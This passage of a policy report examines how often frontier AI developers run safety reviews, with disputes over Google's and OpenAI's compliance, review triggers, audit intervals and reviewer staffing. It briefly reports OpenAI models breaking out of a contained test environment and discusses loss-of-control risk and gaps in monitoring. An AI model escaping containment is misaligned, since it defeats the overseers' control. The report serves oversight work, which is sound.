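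The critics have the better argument about safety, because people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it, whatever the company calls the release. But Google's promise did not define "release" or set a number of days, so the verdict has to be "disputed".

In February 2026, a dispute arose over whether Google had to conduct a new review at all. On 12 February the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. Under its framework, Google evaluates a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The increase looks material, since the updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%.

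The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had also run further safety evaluations, which had found the model safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it.

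Gallagher infers from this that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public had access to the new model for seven days before its evaluation appeared. The inference is plausible, given the size of the jump, but Google's account contradicts it and outsiders can't inspect the model, so this case is also disputed. The second question was still worth asking, because the answer included a claim about extra evaluations that the first answer had left out.

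### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's charge against OpenAI concerns the content of the company's reviews, not their timing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes risk tiers, numbered one to three, for what a model can do. California law requires the company to follow that framework. On 14 September, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project had found OpenAI assigned no tiers when it released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

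OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to its system cards and frameworks, including the older Preparedness Framework. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under that older framework, so it had not skipped its reviews altogether.

The charge that OpenAI broke a promise to assign tiers is hard to support for harmful manipulation, but stronger for other risks. Nolan and Forlini describe tiers in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's framework defines tiers for all of these except harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory.

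The missing tier may matter less for cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework means the model can carry out advanced attacks on its own. That is close to tier 3's description, so readers can roughly work out which tier the model falls in.

Loss of control is the hardest omission to explain. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so the older evaluations can't cover it. The timing is also awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained test environment.

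OpenAI could defend itself by pointing out that it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If using a tier was impracticable for three releases in a row, OpenAI should be able to explain why.

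Outsiders also can't fully check what the watchdog alleges. The system cards show that OpenAI did not publish tiers, but not whether staff assigned them privately. OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" at launch, but doesn't specify which details.

The verdict is "disputed" for all three releases, and loss of control is the part most likely to turn out curtailed. Dated tier assessments for each model would largely settle the dispute. If OpenAI made them before launch, the remaining disagreement would be about publication.

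### What the safety index adds

The Future of Life Institute, a US think-tank, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the 7 July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and that no company got an A in any category.

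WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the study's evaluators concluded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. This is the study's most important finding for a review schedule, because a checker who doesn't compare editions of a policy may record a weakened commitment as a success.

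Gallagher criticises Anthropic for dropping, in version 3.0, its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. But the same version also introduced the Risk Reports, with a six-month limit that outsiders can check.

The index can't replace that check because its grades cover many things besides timing. A company with a C+ could have a perfect record of on-time reviews or a poor one. The evaluators also had to rely on public information for almost half the companies, because Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey.

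### Why there is no overall rate of lateness

The table below lists the cases, along with two brief additions. Anthropic was late with a review in 2024 and disclosed this itself. It published its separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 on time, the month before the law took effect.

| Review or document | Due | What appeared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model evaluations, 2024 | End of a three-month interval | Evaluations finished three days later | Late |
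| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | At first public access, or at general availability | Model card, 16 April 2025 | Disputed |
| xAI's final framework | 10 May 2025 | Framework, August 2025 | Late by 83 to 113 days |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | 1 January 2026 | Framework, December 2025 | On time |
| Google's evaluation of the updated Deep Think | 12 February 2026, if owed | Model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later | Disputed |
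| OpenAI's risk tiers, three releases | At each release | System cards without tiers | Disputed (three cases) |
| Anthropic's second Risk Report | 24 August 2026 | Report, 14 August 2026 | On time |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | *Approximately* yearly | Nothing public | Not checkable |

Without the last row, there are nine cases: two on time, two late and five disputed. The share on time ranges from 22% (2 of 9) if every dispute goes against the company to 78% (7 of 9) if every dispute goes in its favour, which is too wide to be of much use.

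Even a narrow range would not describe the industry, because these cases are not a random sample. Most were included because a company admitted a failure or a critic complained. The Midas Project alone was the source for the xAI case, the Deep Think case and all three OpenAI cases. Punctual reviews attract less attention, and undisclosed failures at companies that no watchdog follows may attract none. These biases push in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

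The public also can't see many of the reviews. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI each owed California a summary of internal-use risk every three months from January 2026, they would have owed fifteen summaries by the end of September, none of which the public can see. That is more than the total number of cases in the table. The number owed could be smaller if any company has arranged a different schedule with the state.

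OpenAI's yearly framework assessments and six-monthly decisions on model reports may also leave no public record. Outsiders can't count on seeing the updated reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office, or the dates they arrived.

Reviews that are cut short are probably the most undercounted. Outsiders learned only from testers' accounts that OpenAI had shortened its testing in 2025. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have had little reason to rate those evaluations lower.

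An outsider can still report results for one company and one duty at a time, and give the number of cases. Anthropic has had one deadline for a Risk Report so far under its present policy, and it met that deadline. This is a good start, but one report is too few to show that the company is consistently on time.

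## Choosing the interval and the triggers

A developer that schedules reviews too far apart can meet every date and still learn about a problem far too late. Scheduling them too close together can make staff rush the work, which was Anthropic's reason for moving from a three-month interval to six months in 2024. No formula gives the right interval. It depends mainly on how quickly a review's findings go out of date and how much work each review requires from the teams under review, but also on whether anything besides the calendar can trigger a review.

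### Three ways to time a review

Homewood and colleagues compare three ways to time an outside compliance review, and the same choice arises with risk reports and framework reviews.

An ad hoc review happens when the company decides to commission one. This suits a company that has never been through a review, because it can wait until its staff have time. But the gaps between reviews can be long, and outsiders have little reason to expect another after the first. The company can also wait until it expects a good result. If it does, outsiders learn little from even a run of favourable reviews, because none took place when the company expected to do badly.

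Time-based reviews follow a fixed interval, and a year is standard in many industries. Outsiders know when to expect the next review, which gives them more confidence that the company will keep up its standards in between. The interval is hard to choose because the company may change a great deal during a long one, while frequent reviews tire staff and make the cost hard to justify.

Event-based reviews follow a trigger, such as a planned release or a serious incident, so the scrutiny comes when the risk is highest. If staff are more careful when they expect a reviewer, that is a weakness of reviews on fixed dates, but it helps when a review is due just before a launch. The drawbacks are that long gaps can open up between events and that a company with many models may face a large number of reviews.

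Homewood and colleagues offer ad hoc timing only as a minimal option. For more ambitious companies, they suggest a review every 12 months, and they keep that interval even for the most thorough version because the benefit of more frequent reviews may not outweigh the cost. This is in tension with their warning that infrequent reviews may not keep up with AI development. The interval makes more sense for the reviews they propose, which check whether people followed procedures, because a company can use the same procedures for several models in a row. Models improve much faster than procedures change, so a 12-month interval doesn't suit capability tests.

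### Matching the interval to the rate of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors check each safety claim about as often as the thing it describes changes. Governance, safety culture, security and incident response change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough. Each training run, release or incident can trigger a review of whether the controls worked and the decisions were sound. Software settings and users' behaviour can change at any time, so automated monitoring would raise an alert when they drift from what the auditor approved. A rare change may still deserve closer monitoring if it greatly affects the risk.

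Under the same proposal, each audit conclusion would state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way the company deploys the model. If one of these changed materially between reviews, the conclusion would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had looked again. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an approved organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amendment to its approval. AI auditors have not yet agreed on how large a gain in capability should reopen a conclusion, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material.

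Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, recommend a similar mix for a company's own auditors, who report directly to its board. They recommend annual audits for governance (who may approve a release, whether bad news reaches the board) and for the more stable technical controls. Findings about the models themselves go out of date fastest, as people discover new ways around the safeguards. They would allow audits of the models every three or six months, but selectively, for instance after a safety incident or an unexpected gain in capability. Automated checks would run continuously on systems such as logging and access control. For unexpected events, they suggest a rapid review that takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance.

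The main reason not to audit everything quarterly is the burden on the people under audit. A formal audit can take several weeks of interviews, document requests and walkthroughs, and much of that time comes from the staff who do the safety work. Even organizations in high-risk industries rarely report auditing the same area more than once a year.

A company can, however, revise its audit plan more often than it carries out audits. Professional standards require internal auditors to redo the risk assessment behind the plan at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. Gomez and colleagues give an example of how quickly threats can change. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the model did 80–90% of the work. An audit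 plan settled in August could have been aimed at the wrong threat by November, and an afternoon spent revising the plan is far less work than another audit.

Both proposals assume that governance changes slowly, but Anthropic revised its policy four times between late February and early July 2026, about once every five weeks. An annual audit that began in February could have spent months testing the company against a version it had already replaced. A policy change should therefore itself trigger at least a short check of how it affects the next review.

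Continuous monitoring can also miss faults. The software flag that disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters also disabled the logging, so a monitor that searched the logs for alarming exchanges would have found nothing. It would have caught the fault only by raising an alarm when logging stopped. Gomez and colleagues add that automated audit tools also need someone to check them, and in principle that chain of checking has no end. It is probably reasonable to stop at a yearly test in which a person switches off a filter and sees whether anyone notices.

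For Northfield, the invented developer, a schedule on these lines might begin like this:

| Claim | What could make it false | Fixed interval | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our models give novices little help with making pathogens | Further training, new tools, better ways of prompting | Six months | A large rise on automated tests, or a new technique for getting past the safeguards |
| Our filters run on every platform | Any change of settings | Continuous automated check, tested by a person once a year | A filter or its log goes quiet |
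| The safety team can stop a release | New managers, a reorganisation, a rewritten framework | Twelve months | A change to the framework, or a release over the team's objection |

The second column is the most important because it lists the changes that would make each claim false. If nobody at Northfield can list those changes for a claim, they have no basis for choosing its interval. The list also helps when Northfield wants to lengthen an interval, because managers then have to explain why those changes have become rarer or less dangerous.

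### When compute set the schedule

The first frameworks relied heavily on effective compute to trigger tests, because developers expected dangerous abilities to grow with the scale of training.

OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that it would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the first edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase in effective compute.

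The multiple matters because a test has to give warning before the danger arrives, and developers can't count on testing at exactly the right moment. To add a safety buffer, Google DeepMind planned to design its tests so that a model would pass them, triggering a warning, while still at least a sixfold increase in compute or three months of fine-tuning short of a dangerous capability.

Suppose Northfield's models become dangerous at 30 units of effective compute. If Northfield tests at every sixfold increase, it tests at 1, 6 and 36 units. The test at 36 comes too late, so Northfield has to set its alarm to go off at 6, even though the model would need five times as much compute to be dangerous. If Northfield tests at every doubling, it tests at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, and can set the alarm to go off at 16. Testing at every doubling requires five tests after the first instead of two,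 but Northfield can set its alarm closer to the real danger and will stop work less often for models that turn out to be harmless.

The buffer works only if developers can predict roughly how a capability will grow. SaferAI's *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* questioned whether they can, in a comparison of OpenAI's doubling rule with Anthropic's fourfold rule. It pointed out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. The risk could therefore change over a threefold increase or less, between two of Anthropic's tests. The argument is sound, and it applies more strongly to Google DeepMind's sixfold rule, but it compares only the multiples. Two of the three companies also set a maximum time between tests.

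The review interval would often have ended before training compute grew enough to trigger a review. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year. The table shows how long compute would take to grow by each multiple at that rate.

| Rule | Compute trigger | Time to reach it | Clock beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | 5–6 months | No fixed period for tests |
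| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 4x | 10–12 months | Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 13–16 months | Three months of fine-tuning |

These times are too long, because effective compute also counts better methods and so grows faster than compute alone. They also describe an industry trend, while a single company's training runs come in jumps. But Google DeepMind, which had the loosest compute multiple, also had the shortest time interval, so under steady fine-tuning it would probably have tested more often than OpenAI's doubling rule required. OpenAI's safety team was also to send a monthly report on the latest evidence to the company's leaders and board.

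The more serious problem with compute was that models began to improve in other ways. OpenAI's 2023 document had already described a hypothetical case in which staff find a much better way to prompt a model and therefore forecast that it will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months. By April 2025 such gains were routine. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI had therefore built automated tests that could keep up with these improvements, and it kept slower expert studies to check that the tests were measuring the right things.

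The rule that replaced the doubling covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards reports don't address. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, an existing model whose conditions of use change significantly (for instance, because outsiders can now fine-tune it), and an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the wording of this rule and other companies' rules.

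By its September 2025 edition, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also tied a risk assessment to the first outside deployment of a new model. Material improvements to that model then trigger further assessments, until the company retires it or deploys a stronger one. Staff may run automated benchmarks after each round of training to help judge whether an improvement is large enough to require another assessment. In April 2026 the company added an earlier trigger. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a proportionate assessment begins when a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches one of the critical levels.

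Some companies kept a fixed interval. METR quotes Naver, a South Korean company, as aiming to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft runs its first-stage tests at least every six months to pick up gains from fine-tuning and new tools. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic also measured those gains in calendar time, explaining that it had no better way to estimate their effect.

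The newer triggers are closer to what people care about, since they depend on what a model can do and who can use it, but they are harder to check. An auditor with access to training records can work out whether effective compute has doubled, although this takes some judgement about the value of better methods. But whether a gain is "material" is a matter of opinion, and the company that wants to release the model is the one that decides. The dispute over Google's updated Deep Think centred on a question of this kind.

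A developer can recover some of the lost precision by naming the tests and the size of the gain in advance. Northfield might promise a full assessment whenever a model scores ten percentage points higher on a fixed set of cyberattack tasks than the last model it assessed. It would have to replace the tasks as models approached full marks, because no model can score ten points above one that scored 97%. Because any list of tests will miss something, Northfield would also need a fixed deadline for its next review, regardless of the scores.

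### Counting releases between reviews

OpenAI's releases in mid-2026 show how much difference the review interval makes. The company released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It tests frontier models before deployment, so these models would have been tested whatever the interval. But the interval affects how long each would have waited for a wider review that looks at the whole company, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do. The table assumes that such reviews fall on 1 January and at equal intervals after that.

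| Interval | Wait for the GPT-5.6 preview | Wait for GPT-5.6 | Wait for GPT-6 Astra | Most releases in one gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months | 6–7 months | 5–6 months | 3–4 months | 3 |
| Six months | Up to 1 month | 5–6 months | 3–4 months | 2 |
| Three months | Up to 1 month | 2–3 months | Up to 1 month | 2 |

A second review each year would have helped only with the June preview, because the other two releases would still have waited until January. Quarterly reviews would have shortened the wait for those two, but both would still have come between the same two reviews. The dates also matter. With six-monthly reviews on 1 April and 1 October, all three releases would have come between the same two reviews, but none would have waited more than four months.

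Adding a trigger would mean a wider review whenever a model is significantly more capable than any the company has already reviewed. GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly have set it off, given its "Critical" rating for cyberattacks. If the June preview would have done so too, and the July release was too similar to the preview to count, only the July release would have had to wait for a scheduled review. With the trigger and a single annual review, OpenAI would then have carried out three wider reviews in the year, including one of Astra at its release. Quarterly reviews without a trigger would have meant four, with Astra's up to a month after the public got access.

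For these releases, the trigger is a better use of effort than a shorter interval, but only if the trigger works. Scheduled reviews limit the damage from a bad judgement about a trigger, and shorter intervals limit it further. If OpenAI had judged that Astra was not significantly more capable, the annual schedule would have delayed its review until January, while the quarterly schedule would have covered it by 1 October.

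The three releases cover only part of OpenAI's year, so a full count would be higher. They came at most 60 days apart on average, whereas Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of one major release about every 110 days. The number of releases between annual reviews would rise from about three at the older pace to six at the newer one. A rapid review of six to eight weeks would barely finish before the next model came out, even if reviewers were always free to start.

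A trigger has to cover models that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A triggered review of a single model should not reset the date of the company-wide review. If it did, Northfield could postpone its six-month review indefinitely by releasing a stronger model every five months.

### Whether a minimum frequency helps

Several laws now require a minimum number of reviews a year for AI developers. There are too few of these companies for a good experiment on whether such a minimum makes them safer, but economists have run a similar experiment on polluting factories.

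*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports an experiment covering 960 plants, run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The regulator's rules set a minimum number of inspections, but it lacked the staff to meet that minimum, and officials chose which plants to visit. For about half of the plants, picked at random, the researchers arranged enough extra inspections to reach the minimum. They assigned the extra visits at random, so officials could not direct them to the plants they suspected. The other plants stayed under the usual system.

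Inspections of the first group roughly doubled, and the regulator cited more of those plants for violations. But the plants complied only slightly better with the pollution standards, and their average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The policy would have looked successful if judged by the number of inspections.

The researchers' explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. They estimate that when officials chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, which were the plants most likely to receive costly penalties. The researchers estimate that an inspection chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. That figure comes from a model fitted to the data, so it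 is less certain than the experimental result. But the officials were not especially well informed, and the same model suggests that better information about which plants were polluting would have reduced emissions further.

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that doubling the number of reviews will double their value. It is weaker evidence against having any minimum, because most of the plants already had some contact with inspectors, so the results concern extra visits rather than the first one. Some of the outside reviews that AI developers have promised may never have happened.

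When a regulator has hundreds of plants and few inspectors, mandatory visits to clean plants take a lot of time away from the worst polluters. There are perhaps five or ten leading AI developers, so reviewing each one every year takes much less time away from the worst offender. Discretion matters more inside the company, where a reviewer has to choose between dozens of models, teams and safeguards. The Gujarat result is therefore stronger evidence against a law that fixes in detail what every review must cover than against one that fixes how often reviews take place.

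In Gujarat the discretion belonged to the regulator, which wanted to find polluters, but under most safety frameworks it belongs to the developer, which decides whether a model is "significantly more capable" and so whether a review is due. A developer knows far more about its models than the officials knew about the plants, but it has less reason to look for problems. The experiment doesn't support leaving triggers entirely to the company under review. If anything, it suggests giving an outside reviewer some visits to use at its own discretion, along with enough information to use them well.

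From 2012 to 2020, the law in England exempted most schools rated "outstanding" from routine inspection so that inspectors could spend their effort on weak schools. The exempt schools had no set inspection interval, but concerns could still trigger an inspection. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could go back if, for example, exam results had fallen or parents had complained.

When routine inspections resumed, many schools lost their old ratings. Ofsted (2022) reported in *A return to inspection* that only 17% of 370 formerly exempt schools given a full graded inspection in the 2021–22 school year were still outstanding. Another 62% dropped one grade to "good", 17% required improvement and 4% were inadequate. On average, these schools had gone about 13 years without a full inspection.

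The best-supported finding is that about a fifth of the schools Ofsted reinspected had fallen below "good", and the triggers had not brought inspectors back in time to prevent the decline or even to record it. The 83% figure cannot be taken as the share of all exempt schools that had declined. Ofsted started with the schools it had left alone the longest, which had had the most time to change. It had also revised its inspection criteria in 2019, so some schools may have lost the top grade without getting any worse. Some would also have lost it under regular inspection, and there was no comparison group to show how many.

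That is a warning against exempting a developer because of its good record. A rating becomes outdated as an organisation's staff and leadership change. This took years in schools, but it can happen much faster at an AI company. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Triggers based on visible trouble are also likely to work less well for AI developers than for schools. Schools produce exam results every summer and parents notice problems, but a safeguard that has stopped working may leave no sign until someone misuses the model.

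The evidence from the schools shows how an inspectorate can go for years without noticing that its information is out of date. That risk is a reason to keep some fixed interval for every developer, however good its last review. The Gujarat results are a reason to require only a modest number of these scheduled reviews and let reviewers decide where most of the remaining effort goes. The school evidence doesn't show how long an AI developer's interval should be, since nobody varied the gap between inspections to see what would happen. It also doesn't show that regular inspection would have kept the schools outstanding.

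## Planning for the reviewers available

Even with sensible intervals and triggers, Northfield can miss its review dates if too few people are free to do the reviews. A review plan should reveal that shortage at the start of the year by comparing the reviews a developer must do, or wants to do, with the staff time it has for them.

### Building the plan

Internal auditors in every industry have to plan around the reviewers available. Their worldwide professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, describes a common method in its rulebook, the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024).

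The planner starts by listing everything a reviewer could examine, which auditors call the "audit universe". At an AI developer, the list might include each family of models, each platform that serves them, the security of the model weights, how managers approve releases and how staff respond to incidents. Leaving something off the list is worse than ranking it too low, because nobody will come back to an item that was never listed. For example, a reviewer working from a ranking of known risks would not have been sent to Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the company had not yet thought of them as a risk. The Institute advises auditors to check the managers' list of risks for themselves.

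The planner then ranks the list by risk, which depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much evidence there is that the controls work. Reviews that the law requires go into the plan whatever their rank. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. Suppose Northfield lists 16 areas. If it reviews the six high-risk areas every year, the four moderate-risk areas every two years and the six low-risk areas every three years, it has 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 reviews to do each year.

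Each review needs an estimate in reviewer-weeks, where one reviewer-week is one person working for one week. The best guide is how long similar reviews actually took. Planners often forget the weeks at the end, when the team under review disputes the findings and the reviewers have to rerun a test.

The planner adds up the estimates and compares the total with the staff time left after holidays, training and administration. Some of that time should stay in reserve for overruns and urgent work. The Institute recommends that the plan state the percentage of hours in reserve and list the reviews that would come next if there were more staff.

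### A year at Northfield

Northfield has 12 reviewers, each with 44 weeks a year for reviews, for a total of 528 reviewer-weeks. Ten reviews at 48 reviewer-weeks each need 480, so the plan seems to leave 48 spare, enough for one more review.

But the plan can absorb an average overrun of only 10%. If reviews take 15% longer than expected, which would not be unusual, each one needs 55.2 reviewer-weeks. The ten together then need 552 reviewer-weeks, 24 more than are available.

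In September a safeguard fails, and managers ask for a rapid review. Five people work on it for six weeks, which uses another 30 reviewer-weeks.

| Work | Reviewer-weeks needed | Compared with the 528 available |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviews as planned | 480 | 48 spare |
| Ten reviews, each 15% over | 552 | 24 short |
| The same, plus the urgent review | 582 | 54 short |
| Nine reviews, each 15% over, plus the urgent review | 526.8 | 1.2 spare |

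Northfield has to defer one review to the following year. It will probably defer the one due to start last, because the others are already under way, but that review may not be the least important.

Now suppose Northfield had planned nine reviews from the start. Its schedule would have allotted them 432 reviewer-weeks, leaving a reserve of 96, or 18% of the total. The overruns would have used 64.8 of those and the urgent review 30, so the reserve would have just covered both.

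Northfield completes nine reviews and the urgent one in both versions, but the reserve lets it choose in January which review to leave out, based on risk, instead of finding out in the autumn. To complete all ten and still absorb the overruns and the urgent review, Northfield would need 582 reviewer-weeks, which means hiring two more reviewers.

The right size for a reserve depends on a team's own record of overruns and urgent requests. In a quiet year, Northfield can use what is left of its reserve to start the tenth review.

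Reviewer time can also run short in one quarter even when the annual total is enough. Twelve reviewers supply about 132 reviewer-weeks a quarter, but three reviews in the same quarter need about 166 at the slower pace. Spreading out the due dates has no drawback if Northfield does it before publishing them.

Reviewers are also not interchangeable. Suppose three of the 12 are specialists who can judge whether a test of a model's dangerous abilities is any good, and each review needs 15 weeks of their time. The three have 132 weeks a year between them, but ten reviews need 150 and even nine need 135. The nine-review plan that looked comfortable would therefore fail too, while generalists sat idle. A planner should do this calculation separately for each scarce skill.

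### What audit offices drop when they run short

Public audit offices have long worked within fixed budgets, and some publish what they planned and what they finished. Canada's Auditor General, who audits the federal government for Parliament, does three main kinds of work. Financial audits check annual accounts, and the law requires nearly all of them. Special examinations look for serious weaknesses in the management of state-owned companies, called Crown corporations, and the law requires one for each every ten years. Performance audits assess whether government programmes work and use money well, and they are discretionary.

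The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *2020–21 Departmental Plan* (2020) made its cuts to discretionary work. The office planned more than 90 financial audits, about as many as in previous years, but only 11 performance audits, down from 27 two years earlier. It also planned five special examinations, two of which it had deferred from the year before. It said it had to invest in computer security and new audit tools, and was reducing performance audits to stay within its existing funding.

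That plan dates from January 2020, before the pandemic brought more urgent work. In May the office told members of Parliament that it had decided to delay some audits, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca (2020), a website that publishes Canada's parliamentary record. The office needed auditors for work required by legislation, and it was also turning to audits of the pandemic response and a large infrastructure programme. It confirmed that it was still doing every annual audit the law required and that the delayed audits were performance audits (openparliament.ca, 2020).

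Deferring a special examination can delay the discovery of serious problems. Between 2016–17 and 2018–19, 13 of the 19 special examinations found at least one significant deficiency. The law protected these examinations less than the annual audits because a ten-year interval usually leaves room to move one by a year. But with more than 40 corporations to examine every ten years, an office must average at least four examinations a year, and if it does fewer for several years, it will have to do more later.

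The office's later figures show why it is unwise to judge capacity by headcount.

| Year | Performance audits | Full-time staff | Spending (million Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 27 | 552 | 88.0 |
| 2019–20 | 19 | 567 (forecast) | 88.7 (forecast) |
| 2020–21 | 11 (planned) | 585 (planned) | 87.9 (planned) |
| 2024–25 | 20 (25 planned) | 752 | 132.4 |

Between 2018–19 and the plan for 2020–21, the office's staff numbers rose by 6% while its performance audits fell by 59%. For 2020–21, the office expected to publish eight fewer performance audits than the year before, but their planned cost hardly changed. Some of the money was probably for audits that would finish later. In 2024–25, the office had 200 more people than in 2018–19 and still completed fewer performance audits.

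The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *2024–25 Departmental results report* (2025) gives the prorogation of Parliament (the formal end of a session) in January 2025, not staffing, as the main reason for the 2024–25 shortfall. The office could not present its reports while Parliament was not sitting. It still completed all three special examinations it had planned, and 100 financial audits against a plan of more than 90, although a change in how it counts audits accounts for part of the difference. Anyone who compares plans with results should record the stated cause beside the number, because extra reviewers would not have allowed the office to present its reports any sooner.

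Deferring audits one year can delay audits the next, as happened in New Zealand. In its *Annual report 2022/23*, the Office of the Auditor-General of New Zealand admits that it could not complete all its audits by their legal deadlines. It blames the pandemic, a worldwide shortage of auditors, and the need to catch up on work it had deferred earlier. Some public bodies also did not have their information ready. The delays hit schools especially hard. England's local audits suffered a much larger collapse.

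The Auditor General's Office of the Maldives was in a worse position. Malika Shahid (2025) reported in *From 576 pending audits 62 reports completed so far* that by late June 2025 the office had completed 62 of the 576 audits scheduled for that year. About 330 of the 576 were left over from earlier years. The office had finished 57 of those, but only five of the roughly 246 new ones. Because old audits made up more than half the plan, the office was unlikely to finish on time.

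The Maldivian office blamed late paperwork for much of the delay to its audits of state-owned companies. It had not begun about 40% of these audits, mainly because the companies had not sent their financial statements. Only 16 companies had met the deadline for sending them.

Reviewers at AI developers can lose weeks waiting for documents or access to a model. A plan should give each team under review a date for handing over its evidence. If a team misses its date, the reviewers can record the cause at once, so nobody needs to argue later about whose fault the delay was.

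Canada's choices also suggest which AI reviews developers will postpone first when reviewers are short. A developer is likely to protect the annual audit that Illinois requires and the framework review that California requires. Voluntary reviews, such as Anthropic's yearly compliance review, are easier to postpone. One audit office is weak evidence for a prediction about AI companies, but developers have a clear incentive to put required reviews first because missing a legal duty can bring a penalty. Legal status is a poor guide to how much reviewers will find, so a developer could set aside a fixed number of reviewer-weeks that legally required work may not use.

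### Telling the board what will not happen

A shortage does more harm when the people in charge don't know about it. Standard 8.2 of the Institute of Internal Auditors requires the head of internal audit to assess whether there are enough resources to carry out the plan. If there aren't, the head must develop a strategy for getting them and tell the board what effect the shortage will have and how the organisation will deal with it.

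Standard 9.4 requires the head of internal audit to tell the board and senior management how limited resources affect what the auditors can cover, and to explain why if the plan leaves out a high-risk area. The board must approve the plan and any significant changes to it.

The advice about keeping a reserve and listing the next reviews is weaker, because it appears in the guidance that follows each standard, which uses "should" rather than "must". The list is still the most useful part for a board member, since it shows what nobody will check because the team is short of staff. The same guidance gives postponing a review of a significant risk as an example of a significant change. A team that treated it that way would need the board's approval to move the review to next year.

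At Northfield, the notice to the board could be as short as this:

> We have 528 reviewer-weeks for 2027. The plan covers nine reviews and keeps 96 reviewer-weeks for overruns and urgent work. We will not review the contractor platforms in 2027. We last reviewed them in March 2025 and rate them as a moderate risk. Until we review them again, we will rely on the automated check that their filters are running. Two more reviewers would let us do this review and keep enough in reserve. We are asking you to approve the plan, hire the reviewers or tell us which other review to drop.

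The last sentence means that the board has to make a decision and that the decision will be on record, so if a filter on those platforms fails in August, nobody can claim they thought a reviewer was checking.

These are professional standards for internal auditors, so they don't require an AI developer to have an audit team or to publish anything. A board can also read such a notice and do nothing. But under the guidance, a budget cut that leaves auditors unable to do their job is a possible threat to their independence, which gives the head of audit stronger grounds for complaint than a staff shortage alone. A developer without internal auditors could give the same duty to whoever runs its safety reviews.

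### The small pool of outside reviewers

Outside reviewers are harder to plan for, because a developer doesn't control their time. METR, which has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's Risk Reports, had only about 35 employees in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite raising substantial funding. Its job advertisements offered salaries of up to $503,000. METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million.

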